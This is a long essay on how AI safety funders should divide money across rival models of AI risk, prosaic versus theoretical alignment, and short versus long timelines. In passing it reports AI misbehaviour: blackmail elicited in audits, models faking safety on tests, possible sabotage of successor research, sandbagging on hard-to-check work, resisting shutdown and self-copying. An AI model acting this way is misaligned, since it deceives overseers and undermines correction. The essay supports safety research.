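Suppose a funder has a 50% credence in each of two models of AI risk and wants to know how much a research programme would help. In one model a catastrophe is likely but the research can do little about it. In the other a catastrophe is unlikely and the research works well.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Share of that risk the research removes | Reduction in risk |
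|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic model | 40% | 1% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Optimistic model | 1% | 30% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Average of each column, then multiply | 20.5% | 15.5% | 3.2 percentage points |
| Average of the two results | | | 0.35 percentage points |

Averaging the columns first makes the programme look about nine times as useful as it is, and far better than it looks in either model. Ngo warned against this with the example of a university applicant. One adviser thinks the applicant will probably get in and regret it, and another thinks the applicant will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. Averaging their views on each question gives a decent chance of a decent outcome, which neither adviser believes.

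Ngo saw this as a reason to combine the advisers' recommendations instead of their credences. A funder can also avoid the mistake by working out a grant's full effect in each model and averaging only the final results. That takes more work, because someone has to understand both models well enough to trace the grant's effects in each.

The type of average matters too. If a funder gives equal credence to the two groups in the 2023 study, the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average is right if one group's model is correct and the funder doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same risk and each could be wrong by a large factor. A funder that hasn't decided which case applies could be off by a factor of six in its estimate.

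### Credences that keep changing

Some people doubt that anyone can put a meaningful credence on a model of AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, not chance. ("P(doom)" is an AI safety term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The paper gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a person who gives a single number hides how little they know about where in that range it falls.

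The width of that range matters only if it affects the decision. In the earlier example of two AI safety teams, Team B's second million does more expected good than Team A's first if the chance of early arrival is below about 71%. A funder who can say only that the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6 should still give both millions to Team B. If the range is 50% to 90%, the figures no longer determine which team should get that million.

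In that case, funding based on a blended estimate is also unstable. When the funder's credence in early arrival rises from 70% to 73%, $1 million moves from Team B to Team A. Under a rule that divides money by credence, the same change moves only $60,000 of the $2 million. This stability helps organisations that have to hire people and plan ahead. But the funder could get most of it by keeping the blended estimate and limiting how much any budget can change in a year.

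### The optimizer's curse

When a funder compares many grants, chance error has probably inflated the highest estimate, even if the estimates are correct on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten projects each cost $1 million. Five are conventional, and the funder correctly estimates that each would do 10 points of good. The other five are speculative and would each do 8 points, but the funder's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 12. There is a 97% chance that at least one speculative project gets a 12. The funder then picks a project rated 12 over all the conventional ones, expecting 12 points but getting 8.

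With only one speculative project on the list, the chance of this mistake would be 50%. That chance rises as a funder considers more speculative projects, and AI safety has many of them.

If the funder split its money equally between separate budgets for the two kinds of project, it would average 9 points per million. That is better than 8, but the speculative budget would still go to a project the funder has probably overrated. Separate budgets limit how much money the curse affects, but they don't remove the curse.

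The proper remedy is to correct the estimates. If the funder knows that its speculative projects do 8 points of good on average, it should lower each estimate of 12 to 8 and choose a conventional project, which does 10. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, since the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that rational bidders adjust their bids to account for this.

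Funders usually base the size of the correction on past results, which are scarce in AI safety. A funder can check whether a research team published useful work, but it can't easily tell whether the work made a catastrophe less likely. One funder could reasonably divide speculative estimates by 2 and another by 50. When the correction is that uncertain, capping the total for speculative grants is a sensible precaution.

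### Disagreement about how to reason

The worried group in the 2023 study gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, though they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Karnofsky thought that the ordinary calculation begs the question when people disagree about method, and averaging the two groups' estimates seems to have a similar problem. With equal credence in each group, the average risk is 10%, which is half the worried group's figure but more than 80 times the sceptics'. Even if the sceptics lowered their estimate to zero, the average would hardly change.

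This follows from the credence the funder gave the sceptics, even if it looks unfair to them. If there is a 50% chance that the worried group's model is right, the funder faces a risk of about 10%. Sceptics who think that long arguments about the future are nearly always wrong should object to the 50% rather than to the averaging.

How often such theoretical arguments are wrong is partly a factual question. One commenter on the study suggested that the worried group relies on theory only because it is predicting a break with history, and so has more to prove. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future usually fail, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of excellent forecasters is strong evidence against it. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. A clear result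 would give funders a better reason to favour one method than any rule for dividing money between them would.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different worry about combining models. They describe their own view and AI 2027 as coherent worldviews that give very different accounts of how technology affects society. They warn that mixing parts of both could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

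This is a good argument against a compromise forecast, such as one in which AI improves itself half as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, but not against averaging the value of a grant across the two models. A funder can estimate what the grant would achieve under each model and weight the results by its credence in each. The calculation is simpler if one of the models is entirely wrong, because there are fewer intermediate cases.

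In practice, it is hard to find someone to make both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, mostly talked past them in his written response to their essay, and they expected to talk past him in turn if they replied point by point. They found it much easier to understand the other side in moderated conversations. A funder could employ people from each camp to assess grants by their own model, but if all the money came from a single budget, each team could get more of it by exaggerating its estimates. With separate budgets, a team would gain nothing by exaggerating. This may be the most practical reason to separate budgets even when everyone has the same goal.

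### When a catastrophe is not a common unit

People use "catastrophe" for different events, so "catastrophe averted" is not a single unit. The 2023 study covered existential catastrophes, while the 2026 survey covered the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. Suppose one grant would lower the chance of an event that kills exactly 10% of people by 1 percentage point, and another would lower the chance of extinction by 0.05 points. With 8 billion people alive, the first grant would prevent 8 million deaths on average and the second 4 million. Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the first, but someone who also gives great weight to future generations should choose the second, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

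These positions can differ enormously. In 2018 Karnofsky thought there was easily more than a 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than he would by simply counting the lives saved. He could not settle whether to value it that much by gathering more evidence about AI.

People who care about the long run can also disagree about which futures to avoid. Some funders mainly want to prevent an AI takeover. Others want to improve the future if humans stay in control, since a small group could use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. To compare the two aims, a funder has to decide how bad a human dictatorship would be relative to a world run by AI, and whether it matters how well the AI treats people. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures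 are good or bad.

In his 2018 plan, Karnofsky measured all long-termist grants by how much they raised the odds of civilisation becoming highly enlightened, empowered and robust. This measure covers both aims but doesn't specify how to weigh empowerment against enlightenment.

These disputes are about values, so the case for separate budgets applies to them much as it does to the choice between helping people and helping hens. But it supports a different division from the one most people in AI safety argue about. A funder might have one budget for preventing takeover and extinction and another for improving the future if humanity survives. Within each budget, staff could average over their models of when powerful AI will arrive and how it might go wrong.

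### Funding only what helps under every model

A funder could avoid the problem by supporting only work that is useful whichever model is right. The joint essay records agreement on many such measures, including independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also records agreement that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that AI alignment is unsolved and deserves investment.

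Narayanan and Kapoor care more about this kind of common ground than about shared beliefs. They warn that even the relatively easy policies will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if these fail there is little hope for more radical ones. A campaign for safety audits may also win over politicians who would ignore one that relied on predictions of superintelligence.

Averaging rival models may require a funder to give up the best grants under each one. The points in this example are invented, and each additional million is assumed to do as much good as the first.

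| Use of the money | If AI soon surpasses people | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for alignment of superhuman AI | 40 points | 0 points |
| $1 million to help hospitals and power companies recover from attacks | 2 points | 20 points |
| $1 million for independent audits | 8 points | 8 points |
| $2 million for independent audits | 16 points | 16 points |
| $1 million each for alignment and recovery | 42 points | 20 points |

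A funder who insists that every grant must do well under both models spends all $2 million on audits. The mixture of alignment and recovery does better under both models, even though each of the two grants does little or nothing under one of them. Robustness matters for the portfolio as a whole, which can be robust even if none of its grants is.

The stricter rule makes more sense when a grant that is good under one model is harmful under the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Suppose the funder paid for a campaign to let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI, instead of alignment research, and the campaign was worth 40 points under the first model and minus 10 under the second. Together with the recovery grant, it would score 42 under the first and 10 under the second,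 so audits would be the safer choice. With equal credences, the campaign option would still have the higher blended estimate, by 26 points to 16.

People who agree that something is worth funding may also disagree about how much to spend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI 2027 predicts that control without alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats alignment as extremely important. Supporters of both views would approve a first grant for alignment research, but they might disagree strongly about the hundredth.

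### Letting the shares follow the evidence

Whatever shares a funder starts with, it can change them as predictions come true or fail. Suppose two views each have 50% of a budget, and their supporters put the chance of some event next year at 60% and 10%. If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each share by the probability that the view's supporters gave to it, and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The first view's new share is

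0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 86%

If the event doesn't happen, the same calculation uses 40% and 90%, and the share is 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%.

Both sides have a reason to accept this rule in advance, because each expects to end up with 64% of the money on average. The first view's supporters think they have a 60% chance of getting 86% and a 40% chance of getting 31%. The other side's supporters expect the same average because they are 90% sure that the event won't happen. The rule requires the kind of concrete predictions that Ngo wanted from AI risk staff before they borrowed from other budgets.

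Finding events on which the two sides differ widely is harder. If they gave the event 60% and 55%, the first view's share would rise only to 52% or fall to 47%. Participants in the 2023 study spent much of their time looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. It pointed out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less.

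Many weak questions can together shift the views' shares more than one strong question. Suppose the first view's supporters give each of ten independent events a 60% chance and the second view's supporters give each a 40% chance. If seven of the ten happen, the first view's share rises from 50% to 84%. But if all ten depend on the same thing, such as whether one company's next model is much better than its last, they provide little more evidence than a single successful prediction, which would raise the share to 60%. The institute did not know how closely its own questions were linked.

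The events also have to test what each side believes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they predict slow effects on society even if AI improves quickly. A funder who moved money away from them whenever AI did well on a benchmark would be penalizing them for a prediction they never made. Better tests would measure how fast businesses hand whole jobs to AI, or whether AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a system to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and the group that wrote the joint essay is working on measures that could distinguish the two futures.

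Repeated surveys can also help, because a funder could use changes in expert opinion as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first time that its panel re-answered a question from 2025, which asked how AI will affect society by 2040. But people influence one another. Both groups in the 2023 study found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. If experts follow their peers and funders follow the experts, funders may count the same evidence several times.

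Being right about the next few years also doesn't prove that someone is right about 2100. The institute raised this problem but did not solve it. A funder might therefore move shares by less than Bayes' rule suggests, and set a minimum for each view it still finds plausible. Without a minimum, if two views each had half the money and something happened that supporters of one had given a 1% chance and supporters of the other 60%, the first view's share would fall to less than 2%. One badly worded forecasting question could then close a research programme that had taken years to build.

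## Should funding be split between prosaic and theoretical alignment research?

Prosaic and theoretical researchers disagree about how much studying today's AI models reveals about the far more powerful systems that may follow. This is mainly a dispute about facts and methods, so a funder could in principle average over both views, but each side has reasons to rate the other's research as nearly worthless or even harmful.

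On the prosaic view, developers will probably reach powerful AI by extending current methods, so researchers should test the models they have, fix what goes wrong and do the same with each new generation. The main reason, according to Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they are studying. Researchers who rely on theory alone can worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, theorists long feared that neural networks would get stuck on poor solutions and fail to learn, while researchers were surprised to find that tiny changes to an image could make a network misidentify it.

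Supporters of theoretical research think tests of today's models provide little evidence about AI much more capable than people, because nobody will be able to check its work reliably. They think researchers need a reason to expect such a system to behave well before anyone builds it. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that launched in June 2026, calls most AI companies' methods "reactive". It believes these methods work for now but give no principled insight into when they will fail.

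One of Resolution's aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to find one for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

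Other theorists study problems they expect in any capable system. For instance, an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts 6 research agendas that address this problem and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

A prosaic alignment researcher may think that a theorem about an idealised learner is irrelevant to anything people will build. Theory could even do harm by occupying people who could have worked on real models, or by helping companies make AI more capable. Resolution plans to review its own work for such dual uses before publishing.

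A theorist may think that training away visible faults leaves the hidden ones in place and makes developers overconfident. Such training also makes AI easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a long debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was "really" safety research, since it also generates economic value. The company maintained that it was, because later safety methods depended on it.

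### Who holds each view now

The term "prosaic" dates from 2016, when the researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was then the best-known organization taking the opposite approach. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and decide (MIRI, 2024).

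MIRI has since parted ways with its agent foundations researchers. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that two of its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment at all. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter objected that a pause in AI development helps only if someone uses the extra time, so MIRI should want such research to continue.

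Two of the clearest current statements about how hard alignment is come from colleagues at Anthropic, of whom Jan Leike is the more hopeful. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour and another AI judges the result. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did much better on these audits by the end of 2025. At Anthropic, a small amount of extra training material reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail, to almost nothing. Leike still considers the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. He plans to build a model that matches people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, and then have it work on aligning superintelligence.

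Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but thinks researchers have not yet met the hard problems, because people can still check what models do and their behavior still reveals misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) is still most worried about training AI on long tasks such as running a business, because this rewards gathering resources and power. Two years earlier, he put the chance of a catastrophe from such training at 20–25%.

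Most of Hubinger's remedies are nonetheless experiments. He wants researchers to build "model organisms", which are models with deliberate flaws, and practise finding and fixing those flaws. A funder can therefore agree with theorists that the worst problems lie ahead without agreeing with them about method.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* went further than Leike, arguing that alignment was on track because companies could fail many times and learn from it, and that people outside Anthropic should "go do something else". Hubinger replied that there might be only one chance, since a misaligned model could sabotage research on its successor.

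Some people have moved between the camps. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed that the British research agency ARIA combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dalrymple now finds AI models more aligned than he expected, and is optimistic about using trusted weaker models to monitor stronger ones. His lowest estimate of the existential risk from AI is still 5%.

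### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a funder with $100 million has 70% credence in the prosaic view and 30% in the theoretical view. Suppose also that a given sum spent on the correct side does the same amount of good whichever side that is, and that money spent on the other side does none. The best split then depends on how quickly returns diminish, by the same formula as in the ten-worldview example.

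| Returns to each kind of research | Prosaic | Theoretical | Expected good lost by a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $100 million | nothing | 17% |
| Square root (four times the money does twice the good) | $84 million | $16 million | 1.5% |
| Karnofsky's guess (ten times the money does twice the good) | $77 million | $23 million | 0.3% |
| Logarithmic (each doubling adds the same amount) | $70 million | $30 million | none |

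Splitting funding in fixed proportion to credence is wasteful if marginal returns are constant. If they fall at least as fast as in the square-root case, the split loses so little value that a funder could choose it for other reasons.

The result can hold even if prosaic research might do harm. If returns are constant, the funder should switch to theory only if, under the theoretical view, a prosaic dollar does more than 1.33 times as much harm as a theoretical dollar does good.

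What other people spend matters much more. AI companies pay for a lot of alignment research, and Resolution's founders believe that most of it has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* encourages independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, and acknowledges that AI companies have no lasting advantage in many kinds of research.

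Suppose the companies already spend $200 million on prosaic research and nobody else pays for theory. With square-root returns, the funder should now give $53 million to prosaic work and $47 million to theory. With logarithmic returns, it should give $10 million to prosaic work and $90 million to theory, even though it thinks the prosaic view is probably right. Reserving 30% of the funder's own money for theory would give theory too little in both cases.

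### What a separate theoretical budget adds

None of these calculations requires separate budgets. A separate theoretical budget would mainly change who judges the grants. Suppose ten reviewers score proposals out of 10, and seven of them hold the prosaic view.

| Proposal | Each prosaic reviewer | Each theorist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audits of new models | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| A modest theorem about a familiar training method | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
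| A new mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals | 1 | 9 | 3.4 |

The panel funds the audits. If it had to fund theory, it would choose the modest theorem, even though the theorists think the new theory of goals is nearly twice as good. So reserving money for theory achieves little if the same panel decides how to spend it.

Whether the panel is wrong depends on why the prosaic reviewers gave the ambitious proposal a 1. Their score is useful and belongs in a blended estimate if they followed the mathematics and doubt that it applies to neural networks, but it is uninformative if they couldn't follow it. The funder could ask all ten reviewers how good each proposal would be if the theoretical view were right, then apply its own 30% credence in that view. But few prosaic researchers could answer that for, say, a proposal in singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry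 to study how neural networks learn.

Choosing grants well can easily matter more than dividing the budget perfectly. If returns grow with the square root of spending, specialists who spend a $30 million theoretical budget need to choose grants only 7% better than the panel's to make up for the less efficient split. With constant returns, their grants would have to be 2.3 times as good.

In a small field, the specialists qualified to judge a proposal often know its author, and they may be too generous to work that resembles their own. They also have little reason to admit that a year's theoretical proposals were poor and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

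Open Philanthropy (2025) covered both prosaic and theoretical research in a single programme. Its call for proposals on technical AI safety listed 21 research areas, including the theoretical study of which solutions training tends to favour and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Listing theoretical areas encourages theorists to apply, but doesn't guarantee them money or a reviewer who understands their work.

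### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic planned for rival models of AI risk without proposing a budget for each. It described three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard it is to make advanced AI safe | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help limit misuse and social harm |
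| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused research can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and sound the alarm so that the world stops building it |

Anthropic called its strategy a "portfolio approach", but most of the diversification came from choosing research that would be useful in every scenario for how hard AI safety might be. It wanted better ways to make AI safe and better ways to measure how safe it is. If attempts to make AI safe kept failing, that would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario, and the measurements would help convince everyone else. Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research would make the most difference. It left room for theory but expected experiments to have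 the most impact.

The plan depends on finding out which scenario is true. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, because a model that passes very hard safety tests could be safe or could be pretending to be. Suppose the chance of a pass is 95% in the optimistic scenario and 90% in the pessimistic one. Someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely should raise their credence in the optimistic one only from 50% to 51% when a model passes. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could tell the two apart, but it expected this to be very difficult.

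Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hopes to learn mainly from real models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's plans therefore still allow for the pessimistic scenario, though Amodei clearly doesn't expect it.

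Critics think Amodei is too confident. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

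An AI company also has commercial reasons not to conclude that its product can never be safe. Resolution's founders considered joining such a company, but stayed independent partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they expect they could say so more loudly from outside. A budget for people whose job is to look for those obstacles would fill a gap in Anthropic's approach, even if Anthropic is right about how to do most of the research.

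### Large bets on theory

For most of its history, theoretical alignment research was cheap. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years for the centre Christiano had founded, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, committed $160 million to Resolution, 128 times as much. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) compares this with Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit, which were about a quarter as large.

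Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), leads Resolution's research. In an interview with Reed (2026), he predicted a crucial "phase shift" in the difficulty of alignment as models pass human intelligence. Other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

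The founders don't think any single line of research is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once. These include learning theory, game theory and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant provides a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

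Coefficient Giving has also made a smaller grant to bring in mathematicians who are new to the field. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, is setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with an initial $10 million. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that staff approved the grant 12 days after first discussing it.

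Coefficient Giving also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which does mostly empirical work on keeping untrusted AI under control. It funds both prosaic and theoretical research generously but has not announced a separate budget for either.

Grants like these can do much of what a separate budget would. Resolution's research directors will have substantial autonomy over their areas, and the organisation will pass a small part of the money to outside researchers. Coefficient Giving's staff had to decide whether to trust Irving and his colleagues, but they don't have to judge each theorem. The drawback is that a large share of the money for theory now depends on one organisation's taste.

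The Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025, spreads its money much more widely. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments and foundations also support it. The first round had more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

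The 60 winners work in fields including learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to study how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could make it safer. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict.

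The programme's first assessment covered feasibility and "actionability" as well as innovation. The first two criteria protect against aimless theory, but they also count against researchers who can't yet say what a new idea will be good for.

### Does AI that proves theorems change what money can buy?

AI now makes or assists with major mathematical breakthroughs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a geometry result that Tsimerman, who had tried the problem himself, called "a really impressive piece of work". Resolution's founders had this kind of progress in mind when they argued that the time had come to automate much of alignment theory. They expect most of their impact to come from automation, which requires a lot of computing power. A funder can therefore now put far more money into theory without finding a mathematician for every extra project.

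The best way for the funder to split $100 million depends on whether AI helps theorists more than experimenters. With square-root returns, theory's best share rises from $16 million to $42 million if AI doubles the good done by each dollar spent on theory alone, but stays at $16 million if AI does the same for prosaic research. With logarithmic returns, theory's share rises from $30 million to $46 million if AI helps only theory, and stays at $30 million if it helps both equally.

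AI assistance has certainly helped experimenters. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and doing most of the work of reading records of models' behaviour.

The best reason to expect theorists to gain more is that they can check a proof. Resolution's founders think this gives them a better way to filter out false progress, and that a proof is "worth a thousand experiments". But a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to choose definitions that capture what people mean by safe behaviour, and the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In June 2026 they judged that AI did not yet match the best researchers in this kind of taste. They also expect their theorems to describe simplified systems, and so to need supporting experiments even when formally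 proved.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual work that is very hard to check. Leike thinks researchers can compensate by letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and asking for repeated replications. One reader of his post doubted this, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same subtle mistakes, so a second copy won't catch them. Human scientists correct each other partly because they work independently and make different mistakes.

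If AI makes proofs easy to produce, a budget for theoretical research should go mainly to people who can pose the right problems and recognise a useless answer. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not working against them.

### Too few researchers and too little feedback

Resolution's founders admit that a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams is one of the main limits on spending, and that their own hiring may make it worse. They also don't plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring.

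The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that plenty of people want to do this research. When the University of Sydney held a six-week programme on the subject in late 2025, Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025) described many mathematicians as wanting to contribute. But it takes years for a good mathematician to become able to lead alignment research, and in the meantime a budget that must be spent each year will go to weaker projects. Two sensible precautions are to make part of a grant depend on hiring, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution, and to let a theoretical budget carry unspent money forward.

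Theorists also get little feedback on whether their work matters. A team that reduces blackmail in audits can measure the drop, whereas a team with a new theory of agency may wait a decade to learn whether it applies. This is a serious reason to keep early theoretical grants small. But prosaic researchers will lose much of their advantage when they need it most. Leike compares aligning models that people no longer understand to improving a test score "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Other reasons for confidence become more valuable as those measurements get worse.

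### Work that fits neither camp

Two budgets would also leave out people who, like Soares and Yudkowsky in 2024, expect neither kind of research to succeed in time and would rather fund efforts to halt AI development. A funder who finds their view plausible shouldn't divide all its credence between the prosaic and theoretical views.

A more common difficulty is that much of the best work combines prosaic and theoretical research. Christiano's centre used theory to look for techniques that would work with existing machine learning. Hubinger studies old theoretical worries in real models. Resolution itself hires both theorists and experimenters, and hopes to apply ideas from its most ambitious theoretical work to today's language models.

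Debate shows why two budgets could handle such work badly. Theorists might prove that honesty is each AI debater's best strategy. The proof is useless if real training never leads the debaters to that strategy, and only experiments can show whether it does. Suppose the proof and the experiments would together do 20 points of good, but either alone would do none. If the manager of the theoretical budget considers only the proof, and the manager of the prosaic budget considers only the experiments, each will value the grant at zero. They would fund the project only if someone showed them both halves together and they agreed on how to share the cost.

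## Should funding be split between short and long timelines?

A safety project can help only if it produces results before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, so the best grants depend on when a funder expects that to happen.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

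The AI Futures Project's update reports that all its authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather have such AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. The authors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development. A funder has to allow for one, and so needs a lower probability.

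The group's simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its full model gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Several of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who introduced the idea of prosaic alignment, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence.

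Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. METR's report is about how fast AI is taking over AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI could take over this research soon, but they expect the next step to be slow because AI companies would still have to collect data in other fields. METR's evidence does not bear on that step.

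The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, he gave a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 years to 100 years. He gave the same figures in July, still four months before METR's report. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2038 comes from definitions, because Ord was forecasting AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Someone who agrees with Tadepalli could expect automated AI research in 2027 and Ord's milestone ten years later.

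People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, though accurate forecasts over 18 months are little evidence about whether progress will stall in 2030.

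### One broad forecast or two camps

Ord thinks most people should not side with either short or long timelines, though the debate is often treated as one between those two camps and a funder could give each a budget. With so many well-informed people disagreeing, it would be overconfident to settle on a narrow range of years. The experts' own forecasts are also much broader than their reputations suggest.

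In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030. His forecast put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Ord notes that 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo and two researchers with longer timelines, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, overlapped a great deal. He thinks a mix of the three would be a reasonable forecast to use.

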